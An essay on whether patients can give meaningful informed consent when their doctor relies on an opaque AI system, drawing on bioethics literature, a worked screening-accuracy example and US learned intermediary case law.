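# Can consent be meaningful when the professional who obtains it cannot explain the AI?

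## How consent passes through a professional

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary agreement to an intervention after hearing what matters to the decision. In medicine, the patient usually hears it from a doctor, who acts as an intermediary, a professional who stands between the maker of a product and the person it affects. The doctor relies in turn on the company that made the drug or device, the regulator that reviewed it, colleagues, journals and, increasingly, software. That software now includes artificial intelligence (AI) systems that suggest a diagnosis or treatment. Many of these systems are opaque, which means that their users cannot tell how the system got from the input to the output. This raises the question of whether a patient can give meaningful consent through a doctor who cannot explain part of the basis for her own advice.

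Prescription drugs are the most developed example of this arrangement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, approves each drug's labelling. The labelling is written for practitioners because prescription drugs need professional supervision, as FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) explains. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists seventeen numbered headings for a label. They cover topics such as indications, dosage, adverse reactions, mechanism of action and clinical studies, and the last is patient counselling, which the doctor carries out.

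The maker owes the doctor an adequate warning about the product, and the doctor separately owes the patient the information he needs to decide. US courts generally treat the maker's duty as met once it has adequately warned the prescriber, a rule known as the learned intermediary doctrine. The maker's warning has to cover every patient who might take the drug, and the doctor selects what matters for her own patient. One party can fail in its duty even when the other meets it, since a conscientious doctor may be relying on a bad label and a careless doctor may never read a good one. But the maker can warn the doctor instead of the patient only because a competent doctor will explain the risks to the patient, which she can do only with the information she has received.

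An AI device can fit the same chain. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) describes IDx-DR, software that screens images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. The FDA allowed its sale in 2018 after reviewing a trial with 900 participants. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) reports that the maker advises clinicians to tell patients that their images "are analyzed" to determine whether they need a further examination by an eye care provider. The wording Hatherley quotes does not mention AI.

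Software that recommends a treatment fits this chain less well than a drug, which passes all the way to the patient's body. The recommendation goes only as far as the doctor. It changes her judgement, and the patient receives an operation or prescription that the doctor could have chosen on her own. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, calls AI a third party between doctor and patient. Citing a 2020 opinion by two Italian national committees, she distinguishes the doctor's problem of whether to rely on the AI from the problem of having no explanation to give the patient. Giacobello also quotes a report for the Council of Europe in which Ben Mittelstadt suggests that the duty to explain would "seemingly be transferred" to the system or its manufacturer, which would place it on the party with whom the patient has the least contact.

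### What consent requires

Writers on bioethics commonly work with five conditions for valid consent. The patient must be competent to decide, the doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them, act without coercion or manipulation, and authorise the intervention. Hawkins and Charland (2008) note in *Decision-Making Capacity* that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes adults are competent. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose account of consent is among the most influential, list seven conditions, which the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* reproduces. Their list adds a recommendation by the doctor and a decision by the patient. The recommendation matters here because it is the step at which doctors use a treatment-planning system.

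A doctor cannot disclose everything, so the law requires her to disclose only material information, which is information that bears on the patient's decision and must be disclosed under the applicable legal test. One such test is the professional standard, which requires her to disclose what a reasonable practitioner would in similar circumstances. A doctor who tells her patient what careful colleagues customarily tell theirs meets this standard, even if the patient would have liked to know more.

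Under the reasonable-patient standard, which US courts took up in the 1970s, disclosure depends instead on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant in deciding whether to accept the treatment. Cohen describes US jurisdictions as roughly evenly divided between the two tests. Under either test, courts mostly look for the same information: the diagnosis, the risks and benefits of the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and what happens without treatment. The patient-centred test also has limits, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, a patient cannot possibly learn every fact that was material to the physician's decision. Any workable rule will therefore let doctors leave some of their reasons undisclosed, and the dispute over AI is largely about whether they may leave out its advice too.

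### The prostate case

Cohen opens his article with a hypothetical patient who has prostate cancer. The two main approaches in the United States are active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and treat it only if it progresses, and radical prostatectomy, the surgical removal of the prostate. His doctor recommends surgery. She explains at length the steps of the operation, the benefit of eliminating the tumour, and the risks, which include erectile dysfunction and urinary incontinence. She does not mention that an AI system had recommended surgery after analysing his age, tumour size and other characteristics in his electronic health record, or that she based her own recommendation on that analysis.

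This consent conversation is good by the usual checklist, because the patient has heard about the procedure, its risks and its benefits, and nobody has pressured him. Because the case involves an operation, informed consent law applies to it everywhere in the United States, including in states that limit the law to surgery and other invasive procedures.

Cohen leaves open how free the doctor was to disagree with the system. In one hospital she might be able to ignore its output. In another she might have to record her reasons for departing from it, or consult a colleague first. An insurer might pay only for the option the system recommended. Cohen also raises the reverse case, in which she overrules the system without saying so.

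### Four meanings of "cannot explain"

Suppose the patient asks why the system recommended surgery, and the doctor replies that she cannot explain it. She could mean that she cannot describe how the system works, that she does not know which facts about him led to the output, that she cannot check the output by her own reasoning, or that she does not know how well the system performs. Medicine already tolerates some of these problems, and they have different remedies, even though people call them all "opacity".

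An AI system's mechanism is the series of steps by which it turns a health record into a recommendation. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, whom Cohen quotes, distinguishes developers who will not share how an algorithm works from developers who cannot. They may be unable to because the rules are too complex to follow, or because nobody, including the programmers, knows exactly which factors go into the result. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. Cohen gives the example of aspirin, which a doctor recommends without admitting to the patient that she has no idea how it works. Pharmacologists now know a good deal about how aspirin works, so it is a better example of a doctor's ignorance than of a gap in the science. But US regulation has allowed for drugs that nobody understands. If a drug's mode of action was unknown, the Code of Federal Regulations (1997) required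 its label to contain a statement about the lack of information. Doctors also cannot describe what their brains do when they have a hunch.

The doctor may also not know why the system reached its result for a particular patient. The deciding factor could have been tumour size, age, or some entry in the record that she would have thought irrelevant. Simple tools do not have this problem. Cohen describes an online calculator that neonatologists use to estimate a premature baby's chance of survival from the baby's sex, whether the mother received steroids, and whether it is a multiple birth. A doctor can change one of these and see how the estimate changes. This is harder to do with a system that draws on a whole health record, and the results are much harder to interpret. Vendors and researchers often offer a post-hoc explanation instead. This is an account produced after the result, such as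 a heat map or a written rationale, and it may not match the computation.

Drugs hardly raise this difficulty, because a drug doesn't make recommendations, and the doctor who chose it can usually say which of the patient's symptoms led her to it. Human judgement does raise it, since an ordinary recommendation may rest, as Cohen notes, on vague memories of a medical school lecture, what the other doctors did during residency, and the outcomes of the last thirty patients. A doctor who gives reasons for a hunch may be putting them together afterwards, much as the software does.

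A doctor might know exactly which facts counted towards an AI's conclusion and still be unable to check it by reaching it herself. IDx-DR is designed for such users. It returns either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to rescreen in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the image, so a primary care practice with no expertise in eyes can use it. The doctor in the prostate case can check more, because she knows both treatments and can judge whether surgery is a sensible option for a man like her patient. But she cannot reproduce the weighing that ranked surgery above surveillance.

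Doctors often rely on other people in a similar way. Cohen imagines a young doctor who phones a senior mentor about a difficult diagnosis, learns that his instincts are all wrong, and adopts the mentor's answer without quite understanding it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the young doctor can keep asking questions and the mentor can be made to defend the answer. Drugs are an easier comparison, since doctors rely on the people who ran the trials to establish that a drug is effective, rather than working it out at the bedside.

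That leaves performance evidence, meaning measurements of how often a system is right, for whom and under what conditions. Daniel Schiff and Jason Borenstein, whom Cohen quotes, ask whether physicians will be able to tell if the training data represent their own patients, and whether they will have error rates for different groups. One case suggests that they often will not. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that hospitals commonly used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted health costs rather than illness, and it underestimated Black patients' needs because the health system spends less on them. Cohen observes that an average physician, or even a hospital system, could not have known this ahead of time, let alone told a patient.

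On this point AI compares badly with drugs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) required drug labels to give the rate of adverse reactions seen in trials next to the rate for a comparator such as a placebo, unless the data did not permit it or the comparison would mislead. Labels also had to cover particular populations and state when no human data existed on use in pregnancy. Cohen grants that a doctor is probably quite ignorant of the trials behind most of the drugs she prescribes. But FDA approval gives her what he calls an "epistemic warrant", a good reason to believe that the drug works, and she can look up the figures if she wants them. Intuition compares worst of all, since few doctors could give a measured error rate for their own hunches. Researchers can at least measure the error rate of software by running it on thousands of past cases and counting the mistakes.

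Performance evidence can make up for much of the other ignorance. A doctor who has it may be entitled to warranted reliance, meaning trust in an output that evidence justifies, even if she cannot explain the output. Cohen contrasts aspirin with a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. The doctor can explain neither, but she has grounds to think that only aspirin works. An explanation cannot replace performance evidence, because a fluent account of a mechanism does not show that patients do better. The 1997 labelling rule accordingly restricted the use of laboratory and animal findings that adequate clinical studies had not shown to be pertinent to patients. Even with performance evidence, the man with prostate cancer cannot learn from the system's average accuracy whether he is one of the patients it gets wrong.

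### Consent to surgery and consent to the use of AI

A person consents to an act "under a certain description", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The patient in the prostate case has agreed to the removal of his prostate, for stated benefits and at stated risks. He has neither accepted nor refused the use of software in choosing that operation, because he has never heard of it. Whether his consent to the surgery is valid and whether he was owed a say about the software are separate questions. They are harder to separate when AI takes part in the treatment itself. If a system helps carry out an operation, its failures are risks of the operation, and Hatherley argues that the doctor must disclose them as she would any others.

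Hatherley distinguishes a duty to answer truthfully when the patient asks about AI from a duty to volunteer the information. He considers the first relatively uncontroversial and defends the second in the thesis. He argues partly from a right, proposed by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Patients cannot use this right if they do not know that an AI system is involved.

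To refuse, a patient also needs an alternative. Today the man could seek a second opinion or another surgeon. Cohen considers a future in which few or no doctors make a diagnosis without AI, so refusing it might mean going without care. He sees nothing wrong with that if AI produces better outcomes across the board, because patients have no claim to diagnostic tests that have been replaced by better ones. His argument depends heavily on AI being better for every group of patients. If the system did worse than an unaided doctor for some group, patients in that group would have a complaint even if outcomes improved on average.

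A doctor also cannot always describe the treatment fully without mentioning the software. Hatherley cites Rosalind McDougall's criticism of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how likely they were to maximise the patient's lifespan. If the system in the prostate case worked the same way, it would consider incontinence and impotence only where they shortened life. A man who would give up some expected years for a better chance of avoiding both could understand every risk of the operation and still not know that the advice to have it was based on a goal he does not share.

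## Philosophical arguments about what a patient must understand

A patient can learn how often a system is right without learning how it reached his own result. In *Does Black Box AI In Medicine Compromise Informed Consent?* (2025), the philosopher Samuel Director asks whether opaque AI is compatible with consent. His employer, the University of Richmond, summarizes his argument in *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025). AI systems now match or exceed human experts on certain diagnostic tasks, so a doctor who wants her patients to do well has a reason to use them. Some of these systems are opaque, and attempts to make them transparent often reduce their accuracy. But if neither doctor nor patient can know how the system reached its decision, the patient's autonomy is at risk. The doctor therefore seems to have to choose between her patient's health and his consent.

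Director tries to avoid the choice by distinguishing two kinds of consent. A patient gives first-order consent when he can learn the clinical reasoning that led to his diagnosis and recommended treatment. He gives higher-order consent when he knows how reliable the AI is, even if he doesn't know how it reached its conclusion. Director argues that higher-order consent is morally worthwhile and compatible with opaque AI. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* defends a similar position, that using opaque AI does not necessarily deprive patients of the information they need to consent.

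The dilemma arises only where the opaque system is more accurate than one the doctor can explain. Director's solution also suits diagnosis better than treatment. A specialist or a biopsy can often confirm whether a diagnosis was right, so a doctor can give the patient an error rate. But no test can show whether surgery was the right recommendation for a man who would rather keep his continence than gain a few years of life.

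In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan objects that a doctor must understand the reasons for recommending an option before she can advise anyone to take it. If she let an opaque system decide, she could not explain why some treatments were offered and others were not, and the patient would lose a significant part of his choice. This objection is serious when a doctor passes on whatever the software produces, but it has less force in the prostate case, where the doctor understands both treatments even though she cannot explain the system's ranking.

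Another objection is that justifying AI by its reliability may bring back the paternalism that informed consent was meant to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how informed consent took over from an ethos of trust in physicians, often on the assumption that the doctor knows best. According to *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (2024), if accuracy alone justifies using a system, medicine may still be paternalistic, with patients deferring to a machine instead of a doctor. The paper proposes that patients decide whether and how AI enters their care. A patient who accepts an opaque system would then "consent to uninformed consent". Patients already do something similar when they ask a surgeon to spare them the details. But the surgeon could supply those details on request, which a doctor using an opaque system cannot do,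 and someone must tell patients this before they can accept it.

### How little understanding may be enough

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), argue that valid consent requires much less understanding than bioethicists usually assume. The patient has to understand that someone is asking for his permission, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be agreeing to. The doctor has a separate duty to disclose risks and other facts, but the patient's consent can be valid even if he does not understand them all.

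The man with prostate cancer meets this standard easily. He knows that his doctor wants permission to remove his prostate and that he can say no. If Millum and Bromwich are right, neither his ignorance of the computation nor his doctor's can by itself invalidate his consent. The dispute is then about what the doctor did not say, since she can fail in her duty to disclose even if he understands the operation well.

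Onora O'Neill's *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion. She considers complete and wholly specific consent an illusion, because people consent to a proposal only as it is described to them. In her view, consent procedures are valuable because they assure patients that nobody has deceived or coerced them. She therefore argues that patients should be able to control how much information they receive and to withdraw their consent.

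On O'Neill's account, a doctor who says "I don't know why the system ranked surgery first" has done nothing wrong, because she has told the truth and the patient can decide what to make of it. It would be worse to make up a reason or present a heat map as the system's actual reasoning, so admitting ignorance can be better for consent than giving an explanation.

### Drugs, unexplained diagnoses and human minds

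Defenders of opaque AI often compare it to drugs whose mechanism is unknown. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reports the argument that consent has never required a mechanistic understanding of a disease or its treatment. The comparison rebuts the claim that consent always requires such an understanding, but it is a weaker defence of any particular system. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, whereas software can perform much worse in a hospital with different patients or equipment, and its performance can decline over the years as patients and practice change. A doctor can therefore learn less about her software than about her drugs from a trial done elsewhere. She can also often see whether a drug is helping and stop it if it isn't, but she may never find out that a diagnosis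 was wrong if nobody checks it.

Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque AI diagnoses with other diagnoses that doctors cannot fully explain. A diagnosis is idiopathic when the cause of the condition is unknown, and doctors make a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out other possibilities when no definitive test exists. Patients consent to treatment after both kinds of diagnosis, and Blackman and Veerapen note that the literature has raised no worry about this consent. They conclude that an opaque AI diagnosis is no greater obstacle to consent.

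The idiopathic case is only loosely comparable, because the doctor knows what condition the patient has and lacks only its cause. With an opaque system, she may be unsure whether he has the condition at all. A diagnosis of exclusion is a closer match, since it can easily be wrong. But the doctor can list the diseases she ruled out and the tests she used, and a colleague may notice a disease she forgot. An opaque system leaves no such list. These comparisons show that a patient can consent to treatment under considerable uncertainty, provided the doctor tells him how uncertain the diagnosis is, but not that she can estimate that uncertainty equally well in every case.

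Human judgement is opaque too. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) uses this point in a debate about science against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of an opaque system. Peters thinks scientists can, and that Koskinen overlooks how much human and AI opacity have in common. If we trust colleagues whose thinking we cannot inspect, opacity alone is a poor reason to distrust software.

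A doctor's reasoning, like the software's, is hard to inspect, but patients have other protections against a doctor's bad judgement. A colleague can ask the doctor whether his advice would change if the tumour were smaller, and can notice if his explanation changes. A regulator can take away his licence. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion may catch an error, while two hospitals that use the same software may get the same wrong answer. If researchers have measured the software's error rate, that gives patients a better reason to trust it than the fact that human reasoning is also hard to inspect.

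### Whether silence deceives the patient

Even if a patient's consent is valid when the AI is opaque, the doctor may still have a duty to say that she used it. The disclosure thesis holds that she has an ethical obligation to do so. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues, 2021) defends this thesis for the eye-screening software IDx-DR and says that leaving out the AI's involvement "may amount to a form of deceit".

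Researchers searched the literature for what a doctor should tell patients before an AI tests them without a physician's oversight. A search on diabetic retinopathy gave 537 records, none of which specified what to tell the patient. A broader search found 11 relevant papers, from which the researchers drew eight items. According to the list, the doctor should say that an algorithm produces the result without a physician's oversight, describe the data that go in and come out, and explain that the system learned from examples. She should mention the risks of cyberattack, bias and wrong results. She should also tell the patient that he has a right to a second opinion from a trained physician, and whether anyone will use his data for other purposes. The items are ethicists' recommendations, and the study did not test whether patients understand this information or make better decisions with it.

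Ursin and colleagues present the charge of deceit as their own belief and do not argue for it at length. Whether the charge holds depends on what the patient would otherwise assume. A man who has his eyes photographed at his doctor's surgery may well assume that a person will look at the pictures. If the doctor knows this and says nothing, she leaves him with a false belief about who made the diagnosis. The prostate case is less clear. If the doctor weighed the options herself and found that the software agreed, "I recommend surgery" is true in the ordinary sense. If she would have recommended surveillance without the software, the same words mislead the patient about whose judgement he is getting.

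In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects the disclosure thesis because he finds all four main arguments for it unconvincing. The article covers only systems that inform a clinician's decision and that stop learning once in use. Hatherley considers only whether a doctor who stays silent does something wrong, so telling the patient might still be better. IDx-DR fits the article poorly because no clinician has to interpret the image, so Hatherley is partly discussing different cases from Ursin and colleagues.

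### Risk

Doctors normally have to disclose a risk if it is serious enough and likely enough. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, one of the writers Hatherley answers, applies this test to opaque AI and finds three risks that can require disclosure. An attacker could alter a scan too slightly for anyone to see and cause the system to classify harmless tissue as malignant. The system could be biased against some groups of patients. And its assumptions might not match the patient's circumstances, which Kiener calls a mismatch. His example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often, because hospitals treated them aggressively. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low rating would be withholding the treatment that had lowered the risk.

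Hatherley replies that Kiener and others exaggerate the danger of altered scans. The more likely motive for such attacks is insurance fraud, and simple detectors scored over 98 percent at separating altered images from clean ones, where 100 percent is perfect separation. Ransomware has already harmed patients by shutting down operating theatres, yet nobody asks doctors to warn patients about it. Hatherley's argument is stronger because Kiener's evidence that attacks are becoming more common concerns hospital networks and conventional cyberattacks, which is weak evidence of how often anyone alters a scan to fool an AI.

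Hatherley argues that hospitals should give unreliable systems a very narrow role or not use them at all. A hospital can first record a system's outputs without acting on them, audit it for bias, and monitor it once it is in use. Asking the patient to accept the risk instead moves responsibility away from the people who could have reduced it. This is a good argument about who should fix the problem, but a less convincing one for not telling the patient, who is treated at the hospital whether or not it took these precautions. If the hospital skipped the testing, the patient has more reason to want to know, and a doctor who says nothing also wrongs him.

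Hatherley also sees a double standard in demands to disclose algorithmic bias, since nobody expects doctors to announce their own prejudices. Kiener had already argued that people know doctors can be prejudiced but tend to think machines are not, so not telling them about the software's bias leaves them with a false belief, while not telling them about the doctor's does not. Hatherley answers a different concern, that doctors may fail to notice biased outputs. He cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's output in favour of one's own judgement, which is most common among experts. This research may reassure us about doctors, but it does not correct patients' belief that machines are unprejudiced.

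Bridges (2024), in *Race in the Machine*, also thinks that the comparison with human prejudice is incomplete. Medical AI probably encodes centuries of unequal care, and Bridges says it may be a form of racial injustice if law and ethics decide that people of colour need not be told that such a technology is managing their health. Someone from a group that a system serves badly could use this information to ask for a second opinion. A general warning that AI may be biased would help much less than the system's results for that group, which the doctor often does not have.

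### A right to refuse

Ploug and Holm's proposed right to refuse AI has two versions, as Hatherley explains. The weak version covers only work done entirely by AI, while the strong version covers any use of AI. Ploug and Holm derive the strong version from a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A patient's concern is rational if he can give a consistent account of how society might end up in an undesirable state, and the account fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. He might fear, for example, that AI will outmatch physicians, that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, or that AI systems will take control of key institutions.

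Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse far too much. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers oversee treatment and its cost, but they have no right to be treated outside it. The strong right would also become impractical as manufacturers build AI into X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, because hospitals would have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who refused AI. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients in such cases could demand less use of AI, which Hatherley thinks severely weakens the original rationale.

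The objection succeeds against a right to an AI-free alternative, but a right to refuse can be more modest. A competent patient may turn down a scan for a bad reason or no reason, and the hospital does not have to offer him a different one. He can exercise even this limited right over AI only if he knows about the AI. Hatherley evaluates the right that Ploug and Holm base on fears for society. He sets aside their five arguments for the underlying right to act on such fears because they do not affect his objection. The weak version also survives the objection. It would cover IDx-DR, since patients can see an eye specialist instead. Ursin and colleagues include this option in their list, though they admit that sending patients straight to a specialist would undo much of the benefit of automated screening.

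### Whether the use of AI is material

Under the two arguments so far, a doctor might breach a duty to disclose while the patient's consent remains valid. Jessica Findley and colleagues, whom Hatherley cites, make the stronger claim that the use of AI is material information and that consent given without it is defective. Their test is whether disclosure would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decisions. They think it would, given the hype and fear surrounding AI.

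Hatherley borrows Cohen's comparison of AI to the half-remembered lectures and past patients that shape a doctor's advice, none of which she has to disclose. He adds that patients' reactions don't determine what they should be told. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions on learning that their doctor was gay, but it would be unacceptable to require doctors to tell them. This is a decisive objection to a test based only on patients' reactions. But AI differs from a doctor's sexuality because it can affect how good the advice is.

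Hatherley also points out that research on algorithm aversion concerns people who use algorithms, and he knew of no evidence that people also avoid professionals who use them. Surveys of patients can test whether they do. He calls the aversion irrational and doubts that a reasonable patient would show it. That is plausible if the patient has seen evidence that the algorithm outperforms the human. Without such evidence, which the doctor may also lack, it is not irrational for a patient to hesitate. Performance evidence therefore matters more than Hatherley allows, since a reasonable patient could be unconcerned about a well-tested system and still want to hear about an untested one.

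### Shared decisions

Some critics worry that AI will disrupt the conversation in which doctor and patient decide together. One reason is that software contains value judgements. DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses, aims to control blood sugar, and tight control increases the risk of dangerous lows that some patients would rather avoid. The other reason is that the doctor may be unable to explain why she diagnosed one condition rather than another. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that opaque AI conflicts with patient-centred medicine for this reason, and Hatherley sums up the answer critics fear doctors will give as "the AI said so."

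Hatherley thinks disclosure would not supply the missing explanation. A doctor who says she used an opaque system still cannot say why it gave its answer, and if that answer is all she has, she has relied on the system too much. This seems right, and it counts against treating a sentence about AI on a consent form as a solution to opacity.

His reply about values is weaker. He argues that textbooks contain values too, and that the threat to autonomy is negligible as long as the clinician knows which values the system contains and discusses the options responsibly. His argument depends largely on that condition. If the doctor in the prostate case doesn't know that her software ranks treatments by years of life, she cannot correct for it, however carefully she talks to her patient. A textbook at least gives its recommendation in words that she can read and question. The patient needs to be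 told the system's goal, not just that AI was involved.

### Disclosure as a way to shift blame

Hatherley warns that disclosure could harm patients. Hospitals, developers and clinicians might use it to avoid accountability when a badly designed or misused system injures someone. It could also make inappropriate uses look acceptable, because a doctor who mentions AI every time can claim due diligence. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, share the concern and argue that consent cannot excuse an AI tool's shortcomings.

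Writers on the other side agree that consent shifts responsibility but draw the opposite conclusion. Kiener argues that a patient who validly consents accepts the risk of AI bias as part of the procedure and cannot complain about it later, at least if the doctor met professional standards. He sees this as a reason the patient must hear about the risk first. *Epistemic (in)justice* goes further and holds that a patient who chooses AI accepts its shortcomings and some responsibility for a bad outcome.

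A doctor could tell a patient about the AI while the hospital remains fully answerable for having chosen and tested it. Surgeons tell patients that an operation may cause bleeding, and this does not excuse a surgeon who operates drunk. Hatherley's warning is therefore a reason to deny that disclosure releases the hospital from responsibility. It supports silence only if institutions would in practice manage to use disclosure to escape responsibility, and he offers no evidence of how often they do.

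### A positive result that is right 32 percent of the time

Director's proposal can be applied to a simple example. Suppose a screening tool detects 90 percent of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of people without it (its specificity). A doctor uses it on 1,000 patients, 5 percent of whom have the disease. The tool detects 45 of the 50 who are ill, but also flags 95 of the 950 who are healthy. Only 45 of the 140 patients with a positive result are ill, so a positive result is right about 32 percent of the time. The tool clears 860 people, of whom five have the disease, so a negative result is right more than 99 percent of the time.

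These numbers are close to those of a real device, IDx-DR, for which Ursin and colleagues give a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. If 5 percent of patients had the disease, a positive result would be right about 33 percent of the time. If 20 percent had it, the figure would rise to about 70 percent, with no change in the software. The doctor therefore has to know how common the disease is among her own patients as well as how accurate the tool is.

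A clinician who doesn't know how the tool works can still tell a patient, "About one in three people with this result has the disease, so I'd like you to see a specialist." That is useful, and probably more useful than a heat map. A patient who hears only that the tool is "90 percent accurate" might conclude that he is almost certainly ill.

But the 32 percent is an average over everyone who tested positive. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group that the developers neglected, and that the tool detects only 60 percent of the disease in this group and clears only 80 percent of the healthy. The overall figures can stay exactly the same:

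| Patients | Ill | Ill and flagged | Healthy but flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Larger group of 900 | 45 | 42 | 76 | 36% |
| Neglected group of 100 | 5 | 3 | 19 | 14% |

If a doctor tells a patient in the neglected group that his chance is one in three, that figure is correct on average but more than double the true figure for people like him. The tool also misses two of the five people in his group who are ill. Better evidence about the tool's performance would solve this problem, and nobody would have to examine how the software works to get it.

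Another difficulty has more to do with opacity. Suppose the patient has a symptom that is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it. If the tool ignored the symptom, the doctor should take it into account, which raises the patient's chance of having the disease from 32 to about 49 percent. If the tool already counted it, she would be counting it twice, and the true figure might be close to 32 percent. She cannot tell which is the case without knowing what information the tool used. Blackman and Veerapen report a similar argument from those who favour explanations, that patients must be able to evaluate probability judgements about their own care and so need to know which factors mattered to the AI. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that opacity undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though medical AI is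 often very reliable.

How much this matters depends on what happens after the tool flags a patient. A one-in-three chance of disease is a good reason to have an eye examination, which will correct most false alarms with little burden on the patient, but a poor reason to remove an organ. The developer also had to choose how suspicious a case must look before the tool flags it. A lower threshold would catch more disease but alarm more healthy people, and a patient who dreads a missed diagnosis might prefer it to the one the developer chose.

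## Court decisions on makers who warn the doctor instead of the patient

A doctor can tell patients how often a screening tool is wrong, and for which patients, only if someone has given her the figures. For drugs and many medical devices, US courts make the manufacturer responsible for informing the doctor, under a rule called the learned intermediary doctrine. They developed it in lawsuits by injured patients who said a manufacturer had failed to warn of a danger. No court appears to have applied the doctrine to an opaque AI system, so its consequences for AI have to be inferred by analogy from cases about pills, vaccines, implants and simpler software.

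### An arthritis drug and a polio vaccine

The term "learned intermediary" comes from a case that the maker lost, *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), which later courts usually date to 1966. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her sight. The drug did this to a small percentage of patients, and nobody could predict which ones. Its maker, Sterling Drug, argued that it had no duty to warn about people with a rare sensitivity. Some courts had accepted this argument for goods sold in shops, where a warning does little for a customer who doesn't know she is sensitive. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it for prescription drugs, where the patient has a doctor. A doctor who knows about the side effect and its symptoms can watch for them and has a good chance of preventing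 an injury that develops slowly, even if she doesn't know why the drug harms some people and not others.

Sterling had made some effort to warn doctors. In 1960 it added retinal damage to the "product card" its sales staff handed out, but the jury heard testimony that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. It did not write to every doctor until January 1963, a month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court replied that a maker who fails to make reasonable efforts to warn is liable whatever the doctors did. An AI developer that publishes its error rates only in a technical document that few clinicians open would be in much the same position as Sterling.

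Glynn Davis was 39 when he took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, in March 1963. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine. Six months before the clinic, the US Surgeon General had reported that this type of vaccine seemed to cause fewer than one case of polio per million doses, mostly in adults. The maker, Wyeth, enclosed extracts from the report with each bottle of 100 doses, and its salesman told the local medical society about the report. But the pharmacist did not read the insert, and nobody told Davis about the risk.

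In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Judge Merrill (1968) accepted that a warning to the prescribing doctor is ordinarily enough, because the choice is a medical one that depends on the doctor's knowledge of her patient, and because the maker would have difficulty reaching the patient directly. At the vaccination clinic in this case, however, nobody weighed the risk for each person. Wyeth knew this because its salesman had helped organise the campaign, so it had to make sure the warning reached the people who took the vaccine.

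Wyeth argued that a risk of less than one in a million was too small to matter. Merrill compared it with the risk of going unvaccinated. An adult's chance of catching polio naturally that year was about 0.9 in a million, so Davis was about as safe without the vaccine as with it. Merrill reasoned that Davis should have had the chance to make the choice himself, because it was so close and the possible harm so serious. Nobody could explain why the vaccine harmed certain adults or identify them beforehand, as with the errors of an opaque system. Merrill still required Wyeth to disclose that the risk existed and how large it was, which a maker can know without understanding the cause.

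### What the doctrine assumes about doctors

The ordinary rule assumes that the doctor controls whether the patient gets the product, understands the maker's warning, weighs it for this particular patient, and tells him what he needs to know. The Washington Supreme Court described most of this in *Terhune v. A.H. Robins* (1978), which Chief Justice Davis quotes at length in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (2007). According to *Terhune*, the doctor must inform herself about the product and exercise "an independent judgment", and she decides which facts to tell the patient.

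Davis also quotes an older New York decision, *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals* (1948), about a thirteen-month-old child who died after receiving too large a dose of a prescription medicine. The judge saw no reason to believe that a physician would replace his own knowledge with a drug maker's judgement. That assumption was sensible for a package insert, but doctors consult treatment-planning software to get its judgement, and in the prostate case the doctor adopted it.

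### Warnings to patients and hospitals

A professional who has read the warning may still not be a learned intermediary. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a county clinic gave a patient polio vaccine without mentioning the risk, although she said she had read the package circular. No doctor was there to weigh the risk for the patient, and the federal appeals court followed the reasoning in Glynn Davis's case, according to the LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*.

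The American Law Institute later put this exception into the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. Under section 6(d), the maker must warn health-care providers who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that those providers will not be in that position.

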